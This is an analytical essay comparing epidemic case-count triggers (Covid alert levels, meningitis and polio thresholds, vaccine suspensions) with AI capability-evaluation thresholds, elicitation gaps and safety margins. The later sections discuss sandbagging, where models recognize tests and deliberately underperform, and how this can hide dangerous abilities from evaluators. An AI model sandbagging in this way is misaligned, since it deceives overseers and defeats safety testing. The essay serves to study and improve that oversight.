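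Austin went into red on December 23 and stayed there for 48 days, until February 9. That was much longer than the 14 days in the table, but those simulations had assumed 331 beds and a higher trigger. The number of Covid-19 patients in intensive care peaked on January 12 at just below 200. If the city had kept the October estimate and its original levels, it would probably have run out of beds.

By March 2021, the county around Austin had recorded 73 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. The alert system may have helped, but city populations also differ in age, wealth, housing and willingness to follow advice, and the figures do not separate these causes.

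### Two levels for meningitis

Epidemics of bacterial meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain, break out in the dry season across a belt of Africa from Senegal to Ethiopia. WHO's *Meningitis outbreak response in sub-Saharan Africa* (2014) sets two thresholds for responding to them, measured in suspected cases per 100,000 people per week. At 3, the alert threshold, health workers step up surveillance, confirm cases in the laboratory and prepare to treat patients. At 10, the epidemic threshold, they begin mass vaccination, distribute antibiotics and warn the public.

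The lower level triggers laboratory work early. A false alarm at 3 wastes some tests and staff time, while a false alarm at 10 can use up scarce vaccine. Early testing also saves time later, because the vaccine has to match the type of bacterium.

Rates don't work well in very small or very large populations. In a village of 5,000, one case is a rate of 20 per 100,000. For populations below 30,000, WHO therefore sets the epidemic level at five cases in a week, or a doubling of the rate over three weeks. Districts with more than 100,000 people should be split up. If a district of 300,000 has 12 cases, all in one town of 60,000, the rate is 20 per 100,000 in the town but only 4 in the district. *Response Strategies against Meningitis Epidemics after Elimination of Serogroup A Meningococci, Niger* (Maïnassara, Paireau and colleagues, 2015) also found that surveillance and vaccination there would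 work best in areas smaller than a district.

An older version of the rule used a threshold of 15 cases per 100,000 a week, averaged over two weeks. WHO advised that once an area had an epidemic, neighboring areas could use a lower threshold, such as 5, because they were more likely to have one too.

Leake, Kone and colleagues (2002), in *Early detection and response to meningococcal disease epidemics in sub-Saharan Africa*, checked the older rule against 1997 records from 174 districts. They defined an epidemic as at least 100 cases per 100,000 people between January and May. Of the 66 districts that had an epidemic, 64 (97%) crossed the trigger, as did five of the 108 that did not have one. In the largest quarter of districts, the trigger caught only 80% of epidemics.

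These results are impressive but partly circular. A district that averaged 15 cases per 100,000 a week for two weeks already had 30 of the 100 cases per 100,000 it needed to be classed as having an epidemic. Both numbers came from the same reports, so a district that reported few of its cases could have a severe epidemic without reaching either threshold and would be counted as a correct negative.

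*Effectiveness of incidence thresholds for detection and control of meningococcal meningitis epidemics* found that the older rule missed many epidemics in northern Togo, while a threshold of 7 or 10 detected them all without a false alarm. A threshold of 10 gave health workers more than one extra week to respond, and a threshold of 7 gave them more than two.

Those weeks matter because the trigger prevents no cases until people are vaccinated. According to *Response thresholds for epidemic meningitis in sub-Saharan Africa* (2015), a campaign that protects people six weeks after a district crosses the epidemic level prevents an estimated 17 cases. *Time delays in the response to the Neisseria meningitidis serogroup C outbreak* cites an estimate of 54 cases for a response within four weeks. A two-week delay would therefore lose about two-thirds of the benefit. WHO recommends vaccinating within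 four weeks, but three Nigerian states averaged nine weeks in 2017.

A prompt response can prevent many more cases. In Reo, a district of Burkina Faso, health workers finished vaccinating within two weeks of confirming that the district had crossed the trigger. Leake and colleagues estimated that this prevented 4,217 cases, or 59% of those that would otherwise have occurred. The estimate falls to 46% if the health ministry's lower figure for vaccine coverage is correct. Both estimates rely on an assumed value for the vaccine's effectiveness, since there was no similar district without a campaign to compare with Reo.

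Simple before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence still. *The Bacterial Meningitis Epidemic in Banalia in the Democratic Republic of Congo* reports that suspected cases fell by 82% after a vaccination campaign in 2021, with an uncertainty range of 20% to 98%. Epidemics also die down without vaccination.

Health workers still use these rules every year. In *What is the epidemiology of meningitis and the impact of epidemic response*, Bita Fouda, Wiysonge and colleagues (2026) counted 190 districts with epidemics between 2011 and 2023, and 12.9 million people vaccinated in response. They also estimate that vaccinating in advance against the type that used to cause most epidemics reduced cases by 68%. The triggers now mainly catch types that countries have not yet vaccinated against.

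### Missed infections and late reports

Recorded cases leave out people who have no symptoms, never get a diagnosis or never appear in official reports, as Clarke, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Seroprevalence of Infection-Induced SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies*. To estimate how many people these counts miss, researchers can test blood samples for antibodies, which show past infection, and compare the result with the number of recorded cases.

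In the spring of 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) looked for SARS-CoV-2 antibodies in blood left over from routine medical tests at ten American sites. *Seroprevalence of Antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 in 10 Sites in the United States* (Havers et al., 2020) estimated that there were 6 to 24 times as many infections as reported cases, depending on the site. The ascertainment rate (the recorded share of infections) was therefore about 4% to 17%. These figures are approximate because people who have blood tests during a lockdown may not be typical.

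A later national survey, *Undiagnosed SARS-CoV-2 seropositivity during the first 6 months of the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested about 8,000 adults with no earlier diagnosis. It estimated 4.8 undiagnosed infections for each diagnosed one between May and July 2020. At that ratio, case counts included one in every 5.8 infections, or about 17% (uncertainty range 13% to 26%).

Other places recorded a larger share of their infections. In Hiroshima, infections were 1.7 to 3.5 times the reported number, according to *A longitudinal study of anti-SARS-CoV-2 antibody seroprevalence in a random sample*. But the survey's three rounds found antibodies in only one, two and seven people, so chance could explain much of the variation between rounds.

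The records are also out of date. People infected today may not have symptoms for five days, and then they have to get a test, wait for the result and appear in the statistics. The authority needs more time to bring in restrictions. Infections keep growing all the while. If they grow at a steady rate, the number of infections when action begins is:

true incidence = (trigger level ÷ ascertainment rate) × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

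Incidence is the number of new infections in a given population and period. The division corrects for infections that surveillance missed, and the power of 2 adds the growth during the delay.

Suppose a city closes its restaurants when it records 100 cases per 100,000 people in a week, but it records only one in every 5.8 infections. The 100 cases then represent 580 infections. If 10 days pass between infection and the closing of restaurants, and infections double every 5 days, they double twice. By the time the restaurants close, weekly infections have reached 580 × 4 = 2,320 per 100,000, about 23 times the number in the rule. Given the survey's uncertainty about the share of infections recorded, the figure could be anywhere from 1,520 to 3,120.

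Delay matters much less in a slow epidemic. If infections double every 20 days, they grow by a factor of only 1.4 in the same 10 days, and the restaurants close at about 820 infections. In the fast epidemic, five more days of delay would do as much harm as missing half the cases that the city now finds.

To close the restaurants at 1,000 infections per 100,000 in the fast epidemic, the city should set the trigger at 1,000 ÷ 5.8 ÷ 4, or about 43 recorded cases per 100,000.

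Counting intensive-care patients makes the first correction steadier but much larger. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need a hospital and that 30% of those would need intensive care, or about 1.3% of all infections. A hundred intensive-care cases in a week therefore correspond to roughly 7,600 infections. Patients reached hospital about 10 days after infection, so if infections doubled every 5 days, there would be about 30,000 new infections a week by the time they arrived.

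The formula works only if the ascertainment rate, the share of infections that are recorded, stays the same. If infections double while overloaded laboratories detect half the share they did before, recorded cases don't rise. Yang and colleagues rejected case counts for Austin because rises and falls often reflected changes in testing, and rejected deaths because deaths came about three weeks too late. They chose hospital admissions, which arrive later than positive tests but depend much less on how many tests a city runs.

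### The incentive to test less

A government can keep recorded infections below a trigger by testing fewer people. Suppose a German county has 300 infections per 100,000 people in a week and records 40% of them. Its official rate is 120, so the restrictions apply. If it tests less and records only 30%, the official rate drops to 90, and the restrictions end after a few days although just as many people are being infected.

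Individuals have a similar incentive to avoid testing if a positive result means losing two weeks' pay. More testing can also bring restrictions sooner. Germany's law required pupils to take two tests a week to attend school, which would have uncovered otherwise unrecorded infections and pushed counties toward the trigger.

In June 2020, President Trump told a rally in Tulsa that he had asked officials to slow testing because more tests found more cases. His aides said he was joking. He was complaining about published numbers rather than a formal trigger. It is hard to prove that any government tested less to avoid a trigger, because testing also falls when supplies run out or people lose interest.

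Some places, including Illinois, guarded against this by tracking the share of tests that came back positive. If a county tests only people who are obviously ill, it finds fewer cases, but a larger share of its tests are positive. Hospital admissions are harder to lower by testing less, because very sick people go to hospital whatever the testing policy.

The meningitis rule avoids some of the problem by counting suspected cases, which a health worker can identify from a fever and a stiff neck. Bita Fouda and colleagues note that confirming an epidemic also takes at least ten positive samples of spinal fluid, so a shortage of laboratories can still delay the response. A district that crosses the threshold gets vaccine rather than a curfew, so its officials have a reason to report cases instead of hiding them.

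### One case of polio

A single case of polio is enough to start an emergency response. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, and most infected people have no symptoms. One paralyzed child therefore suggests that around 200 people have been infected. A trigger of five cases would delay the response until about 1,000 people had been infected.

The number of infections that occur before the first case of paralysis varies widely. If each infection has a 1 in 200 chance of causing paralysis, there is an even chance that the first paralysis occurs within about 140 infections, and a 5% chance that the virus infects nearly 600 people without paralyzing anyone (0.995^598 ≈ 0.05). Paralysis usually appears one to three weeks after infection, so the virus has more time to spread before doctors see the case.

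In 2006 the World Health Assembly, which sets WHO's policies, urged polio-free countries to begin large vaccination campaigns within four weeks of confirming a case. A one-case trigger is tolerable because the response does so little harm. Vaccinating children who were not at risk takes money and effort but doesn't require closing their schools.

The ratio also depends on the type of poliovirus, and type 2 paralyzes only about one in 2,000 of the people it infects. In July 2022, New York State announced that an unvaccinated man in Rockland County had been paralyzed by a type 2 virus descended from an oral vaccine. Wastewater tests then found related viruses in several counties, and the governor declared an emergency in September. No other American was paralyzed by polio that year, but hundreds of people could have caught this type of virus without a second case of paralysis. Wastewater testing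 can detect the virus before it paralyzes anyone.

### Vaccine side effects

Drug regulators also act on small numbers of reports, but they usually don't fix the number in advance. They compare the number of reports with the number of cases they would expect without the drug, and judge whether the difference is worrying.

RotaShield was the first vaccine licensed in the United States against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. In trials before its approval in August 1998, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and can block it. The rate was about twice as high in the vaccinated group, but with so few cases, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

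By July 7, 1999, the national system for reporting side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception after vaccination. Nine days later, the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. Before the vaccine, roughly 51 infants in 100,000 developed the condition each year. At that rate, about 15 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose (1.5 million × 51/100,000 ÷ 52). Only 11 of the reported cases had clearly begun within that week.

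The real number of cases was probably higher than the 11 reported, because doctors report only some of the illnesses they see after vaccination, so a count below the expected 15 was not reassuring. Early data from Minnesota and northern California also pointed to a risk. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October, and later research put the risk at about one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, a trial with 10,054 vaccinated infants would produce about one extra case, too few to tell from chance.

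The suspension protected American infants, few of whom died of rotavirus. In poorer countries, the virus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, and the vaccine's benefit there would have been much larger than its risk. The two vaccines that replaced RotaShield each had to be tested in trials of more than 60,000 infants, and American infants did not get the first of them until 2006.

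Regulators acted faster in the second American case. On April 13, 2021, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six women who received it developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, and one of them died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, so there was less than one reported case per million doses.

Six cases were alarming because the women also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. The combination of clots and low platelets is extremely rare, and European regulators had just linked it to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way. The pause also gave the agencies time to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make these patients worse.

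The agencies lifted the pause on April 23, after finding 15 cases among about 8 million doses and concluding that the benefits outweighed the risk. By the end of August, the count had reached 54 among 14.1 million doses, or 3.8 per million, over four times the rate in the first reports. Part of the increase came from a broader case definition that included clots elsewhere in the body, and part from cases that doctors had not yet recognized or reported in April. In December, the CDC advised Americans to choose the other available vaccines.

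The ten-day pause delayed few vaccinations, because Johnson & Johnson's vaccine made up less than 5% of the doses given in the United States and people could get two others. It may have done more harm to public confidence, which is harder to measure. A country with no other vaccine would have had to weigh six cases of clotting against the Covid-19 infections the vaccine could have prevented in those ten days.

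## Evaluation triggers and case-count triggers compared

A developer using a capability trigger acts on harm that a model could make possible, while a health authority using a case-count trigger responds to harm that has already happened.

| | Capability trigger | Case-count trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the measurement | What a model could help someone do | Infections, illnesses or injuries |
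| Timing of the signal | Before release, if testers draw out the ability | After people have fallen ill |
| What hides the truth | Weak elicitation, sandbagging | Undiagnosed cases, late reports |
| Who measures | Mostly the developer | Doctors, laboratories and health authorities |
| Gain from a low figure | An earlier or wider release | Open shops and schools, or continued sales of a drug |
| Lifting the restriction | Possible once safeguards improve, but the ability remains | Possible once cases fall |

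A low figure is convenient under both kinds of trigger, but an AI developer has more control over it. A German official who wanted restaurants to stay open depended on results from many doctors and laboratories, while an AI company can choose the tests, run them and interpret the scores. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and capability thresholds create a similar incentive. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems throughout their use, would require evaluators to be financially independent of the companies deploying the systems. That would remove one motive for weak testing, although an independent evaluator with a small budget could still produce a score that is too low.

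### The overshoot formula

The formula for infections at the moment restrictions begin has a close counterpart for AI:

real capability when action begins = threshold × elicitation gap × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The elicitation gap here is the ratio of real capability to measured capability. Multiplying measured capability by the gap is like dividing a case count by the ascertainment rate, so a twofold gap corresponds to a surveillance system that records half of all infections.

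Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer will restrict any model that can complete tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours. Its testers draw out only half of what a capable user could, so a model that tests at 8 hours can do 16-hour tasks. The restriction takes four months to take effect, and capability doubles every four months. By then the developer's models can do 32-hour tasks (8 × 2 × 2), four times the limit in the rule. If the testers drew out the model's full capability, or if the restriction took effect immediately, the figure would be 16 hours. With an eight-month delay, it would be 64.

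The formula's last term, growth during the delay, doesn't always apply. Unlike an outbreak, which keeps spreading while officials deliberate, a model stops changing once its training ends. If the developer tests the exact version it plans to release and holds it back until the restriction is ready, the growth term drops out, leaving only the elicitation gap. Delay matters when the developer keeps training the model and using new versions internally, or when a government is trying to restrict every company's best models at once. It can also matter after release, if users find better harnesses.

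The multiplication also requires a quantity that can keep doubling, such as task length. It doesn't work for test scores, since a model that scores 60% will not score 120% with better elicitation. Longer tasks also don't translate directly into more danger. A hospital can estimate how many beds 2,000 infections will fill, but nobody can say how many more attacks would follow if models could do 32-hour tasks instead of 8-hour ones.

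### Estimating what the measurement misses

Both formulas require knowing how much the measurement misses. Epidemiologists can estimate this with antibody surveys, which work best with a random sample because it includes people who never felt ill or asked for a test. *Global seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies*, a review of such surveys, put infections at about 18 times the recorded number. The ratio ranged from 6 in one region to 602 in another, so a correction that works in one place could be badly wrong elsewhere.

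The surveys also have errors. Correcting for antibody test accuracy typically changed a survey's estimate by 1.1 percentage points, which is a lot when the typical survey found antibodies in only 4.5% of people.

Deaths provide a second estimate of the share of cases that a country records. *Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections* compared each country's ratio of deaths to recorded cases with the ratio expected if the country recorded every case with symptoms. For example, if a disease kills 1% of the people who develop symptoms but a country records one death for every 20 cases (5%), the country is probably recording about a fifth of its cases, assuming its death count is fairly complete. The method doesn't use antibody tests, so it can help check the surveys.

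AI testers have no established equivalent for estimating how much ability their tests missed. Testing a model on a random sample of tasks would help them estimate its performance on similar tasks, but only with the same prompts, tools and budget. To find missed ability, they must get the model to show it, and a second attempt can fail for the same reason as the first.

The nearest substitute is to retest an old model with newer methods. GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score rose after OpenAI changed the harness, which implies an original gap of at least 2.9-fold between measured and actual performance. But that figure covers one model on one test, and a better harness might reveal a larger gap. The gap is known for password-locked models only because researchers created it.

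Unlike a virus, a model may also recognize a test and deliberately underperform on it, which is called sandbagging. Infected people may avoid getting tested, but researchers can correct for this by choosing people at random. Choosing tasks at random may not correct for sandbagging, because a model can underperform on every task in the sample. If newer models are better at recognizing tests and more inclined to underperform on them, the gap between measured and actual ability could widen as the abilities become more dangerous. Estimates of the gap from older models would then be too low.

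Health authorities can also learn from many past epidemics. Leake and colleagues checked the meningitis rule against 66 known epidemics, but nobody has a comparable list of models known to have crossed a capability threshold. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which treats AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet, argues that a well-founded probability requires either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as in poker, and that neither exists for AI catastrophes. Without one of these, a developer can't work out how often a model that crosses its threshold would cause serious harm, or how often a restriction would be unnecessary.

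### Restrictions that end and abilities that stay

Under Germany's emergency brake, a county could reopen once recorded infections fell. A restriction triggered by a capability evaluation has no similar end point, because a model that can write exploits today will still be able to write them next year. A developer may still reasonably lift the restriction if defenders have fixed the flaws the model could exploit or if the model's safeguards have improved.

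Whether anyone can restrict a model later depends on who controls it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied epidemic surveillance methods to news reports of AI incidents. After adjusting for media attention and tool availability, it found that the level of deepfake incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the data. People had copied the deepfake software thousands of times, and no company or regulator could recall it. By contrast, Uber suspended all its self-driving operations after a fatal crash in 2018.

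The deepfake result is approximate, since the researchers estimated how widely people used the tools from the number of users who had bookmarked them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. But the contrast applies well to language models. The owner of a hosted model can withdraw it, as Uber can take its fleet off the road. Copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation, like the deepfake software, so a restriction triggered only after harm occurs may come too late to work.

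### Whether to wait for recorded harm

Few authors directly compare evaluation triggers with case-count triggers. Authors who borrow from epidemiology mostly compare disease with recorded AI incidents, or the slow response to Covid-19 with the response to AI in general.

Few people argue outright that governments should wait until AI has hurt someone. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which opposes waiting, collects several statements that lean that way. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and several of the state's members of Congress opposed an AI bill partly because it addressed risks that nobody had yet observed. Martin Casado, a technology investor, wrote that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* calls for strong evidence of risk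 before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

Of these, only the objection to the California bill comes close to requiring recorded harm. A good laboratory study might satisfy Casado or the seventeen authors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modeling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, along with observed harm. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much to trust tests.

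The Knight essay objects more fundamentally to acting on capability. It argues that the risks of AI are hard to determine before deployment, and that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email may be marketing or part of a fraud, and the model that writes it lacks the information to distinguish the two. The essay would put most defenses elsewhere, for instance in email filters and in checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. It also warns that restricting AI's hacking ability could hurt defenders more than attackers.

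But the essay also recommends that governments prepare before harm occurs, with early-warning systems and rules for reporting incidents. It acknowledges that regulators could be too late if people adopted AI very quickly for important tasks, but says no examples of such rapid adoption had been seen when it was written.

Drug withdrawal does not clearly support waiting for reports of harm. American officials suspended the RotaShield vaccine only after such reports, but the vaccine had already passed clinical trials, so the reports were a second check. Officials could also compare them with the number of cases to expect without the vaccine.

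Records of AI harm give officials much less evidence to act on. Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving incidents in a database of news reports with the crash reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The correlation between the two was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match, which suggests that the database is a poor guide. They also used each source to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that experts should judge the state of a risk using incident data and their own knowledge, rather than rely on automatic triggers based on counts.

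It can even be unclear what counts as one case. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the same database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12 entries, but estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, because some entries summarized many conversations. Three of the 12 described safety tests. A trigger set at 100 cases would not have taken effect in 2025 if officials had counted entries, but the estimated number of harms was at least 100 times that threshold.

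Even with a clear case definition, a count can miss attacks that nobody traces to AI. Leicht points out in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that such an attack may look like the work of an unusually skilled criminal group.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of the incidents it studied, and evidence of continuous monitoring in only 9.4%. Companies and authorities mostly withdrew the AI systems in response to harm. Waiting for harm may be acceptable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but the figures come from recorded incidents, so they can't show how much harm went unnoticed.

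### Whether a count of harms always comes too late

The opposite claim is that AI is improving too fast for case counts to keep up with the damage. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* reports an analogy from the philosopher Will MacAskill. Early in 2020, news stories said it was too soon for alarm because the coronavirus had infected only 300 people outside China, but people who looked at the growth rate expected millions. If infections doubled every five days, 300 would become about 300,000 in 50 days.

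In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna argued that a timely response to the virus meant acting before people agreed there was a serious problem, and she expected the same to be true of advanced AI. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most didn't stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a failure to recognize that the virus had already crossed a threshold.

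These are good arguments for acting early, but they don't show that counting cases is useless. The cases in China were the warning, and governments that had responded to them would have been using a case count with a much lower trigger.

Fast growth alone doesn't make a case-count trigger too late either. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows about 24 times more slowly than infections that double every five days. Those infections would double twice during a ten-day delay, while AI capability would double about once in the three to four months that Anthropic probably took to discover its models' first breach. If a law took two years to pass, capability would double six times in that period, a 64-fold increase. Harm may also grow at a different rate from capability, because it depends on how many people misuse the models and how well others defend themselves.

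A case-count trigger fails more clearly when no small harms precede a large one. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, points out that the incidents of that summer, including the Hugging Face breach, caused no consequential harm. A count of deaths or major damage would still have been zero, but a count of break-ins would have included these incidents, so what a trigger counts can matter more than its threshold.

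The first case is also more tolerable in some fields than in others. One paralyzed child is a tragedy, but it allows health workers to vaccinate before polio paralyzes many more. The first AI-assisted fraud can also prompt banks to improve their checks. If the first successful misuse of a biology model starts a pandemic, even a trigger set at one case comes too late. *warning shots a theory* argues that a single AI incident could kill everyone, and that a smaller disaster might not come first. Even without that possibility, the risk of an attack that killed thousands would be reason enough to act on capability before the first case.

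Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence of severe harms, but acknowledges that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. It would postpone work on some risks until more is known about the capabilities behind them, on the expectation that developers will still foresee the danger in time. If developers miss one of those capabilities, the first recorded harm could be the only warning.

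## Ways to design a threshold that allows for error

A developer that knows its tests can be wrong has to decide which mistake it would rather make. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do 19 times as much harm as needlessly restricting a safe one, and count the harm of a needless restriction as 1. If the model has a probability p of being dangerous, the expected harm is 19p for a release and 1 − p for a restriction. The two are equal at p = 5%, so the developer should restrict above that. In general, it should restrict when:

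p > harm of a needless restriction ÷ (harm of a needless restriction + harm of a miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a needless restriction, the cutoff is 20%. If it is 999 times as bad, as it might be for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the cutoff is 0.1%. These ratios are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. But the formula shows why a developer should not wait for proof of danger when a miss would be catastrophic, and why it needs more evidence before imposing a restriction that is itself very harmful.

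### Precautionary classification

A developer can act on a low probability that a model is above the threshold by treating it as above until the developer can show that it is below. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, applying its ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level 3") safeguards, which it had designed for models that could substantially help people with a basic technical education make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could no longer rule out this capability as clearly as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that Opus 4 had it.

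OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software for a customer. The company rated it High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence.

The burden of a precautionary rating depends on how many legitimate users want what the safeguards block. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a narrow filter in biology inconveniences a small group. In cybersecurity, defenders ask for the same exploits as criminals, so a precautionary rating can obstruct a whole profession.

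A precautionary rating can also last indefinitely. More than a year after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still rating its flagship model, Astra, High in biology as a precaution. If missing a dangerous capability would be so harmful that a developer restricts any model with more than a 0.1% chance of having it, hardly any test could bring the probability below that cutoff, and every capable model would stay restricted. A developer can partly avoid this by announcing in advance what test result would end the restriction.

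Precaution does not help when a weak test gives a falsely reassuring score, because the developer then believes it has ruled out the danger.

### The size of a safety margin

A safety margin deals with that problem by moving the trigger down, so that a score can be too low and still lead to action in time. The overshoot formula, which multiplies a threshold by the elicitation gap and by growth during the delay, gives the size of the margin when it is turned around:

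trigger = danger level ÷ (elicitation gap × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time))

The delay is the time between tests plus the time needed to apply the restriction, because a model could cross the trigger the day after a test. Suppose danger begins when a model can do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and a restriction takes a month to apply. The table shows where the trigger should be.

| Elicitation gap | Time between tests | Doubling time of capability | Trigger |
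|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 months | 4 months | 9.5 hours |
| 2.5 | 6 months | 4 months | 4.8 hours |
| 4 | 2 months | 4 months | 5.9 hours |
| 2.5 | 2 months | 2 months | 5.7 hours |

The last row matters because progress may be speeding up. In an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A developer's margin based on the earlier growth rate would now be too small.

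In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to design "early warning" tests that a model would pass before reaching a critical capability level, leaving a margin for its capabilities to grow between rounds of testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also recommends margins, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

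A safety margin can easily become too large when several groups each add their own. If the test team, the risk team and the company's leaders each halve the trigger, it ends up at an eighth of the danger level. If capability doubles every four months, the restriction then starts a year before it is needed. The developer should therefore apply the margin once and publish the assumptions behind it.

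Better testing can also justify a smaller margin. Reducing the elicitation gap from 4 to 2 doubles the trigger, which delays restrictions by four months in this example. A faster response also helps. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a system that can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. People may take much longer to decide to give that order.

### When to test again

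In their early policies, Google DeepMind and Anthropic scheduled tests partly by "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and Anthropic after every fourfold increase. Both also planned to test about every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

A testing schedule based on effective compute adjusts when progress speeds up. Suppose a test is due after every fourfold increase. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, a test is due about every 7.6 months. If progress doubles in speed, so that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, a test is due about every 3.8 months. Testing every six months would be too often in the first case and too seldom in the second.

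A retesting schedule based on compute misses improvements that need no training. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, and this schedule would not have triggered a new test. To catch these improvements, a developer could also retest whenever a newly published method raises scores on a public benchmark by more than a set amount.

OpenAI reviews a model's safety just before employees get access and again just before customers do, so that it checks for mistakes before more people are exposed to them. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

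Retesting costs more in labor than in computing. Ten attempts at each of 200 hacking tasks would cost $20,000 at AISI's average of $10 per attempt, while tuning a new harness can take skilled engineers weeks.

### Several indicators

A developer that relies on one test can clear a dangerous model because of a single low score. A developer that uses several tests needs a rule for combining their results. Suppose that each of three tests misses 30% of the models that have crossed the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and that the tests' errors are independent.

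| Rule for restricting | Crossings missed | Safe models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| One test is positive (only one given) | 30% | 10% |
| Any of three is positive | 2.7% | 27% |
| At least two of three are positive | 22% | 2.8% |
| All three are positive | 66% | 0.1% |

The "any of three" rule suits a danger such as a pandemic, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Requiring two positive results makes more sense when the restrictions themselves would do a lot of damage. The gains will be smaller than in the table, because weak elicitation or sandbagging can make all three tests miss a dangerous capability at the same time.

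Different kinds of indicators are less likely to fail together, but they may be hard to reconcile. METR's investigation of Anthropic found that benchmark scores were rising about twice as fast as before, while employees using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both could be right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for experiments to finish. The employees' figure also came from informal polls and interviews.

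AI progress can look less alarming on real work than on benchmarks. Naam points to OpenAI's data on the length of tasks its models can complete 80% of the time inside the company. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. METR's newer tests suggest one reason. Newsroom America reports that in one of them, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their performance on coding tasks was still improving exponentially.

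With indicators this far apart, a developer that has not chosen its rule in advance can pick whichever result is most convenient.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders recommend basing shared industry thresholds on a more general indicator, perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models.

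Testers can calculate perplexity from the model's own probabilities, without a harness or a task, so poor prompting should hardly affect it. But according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity doesn't show which abilities a model has. It might work as a trigger for more thorough tests, much as training compute does now, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model can help make a weapon.

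### Outside testers with authority over the finding

Outside testers already examine many models, but the developer usually decides what their results mean. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged its conclusion inadequately supported. METR considered a survey of how staff used the models to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed it. METR also thought the argument did not account for a possible large speed-up in AI research. By November, METR estimated that a speed-up of about that kind had occurred.

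That November estimate bears directly on one of Anthropic's thresholds, which concerns a doubling of the rate of progress. METR's figure of 1.9 is just below 2, and its uncertainty range extends above and below 2. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed". This was her own reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. METR can publish such a view but cannot make Anthropic act on it. Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, so other researchers cannot fully check either organization's position.

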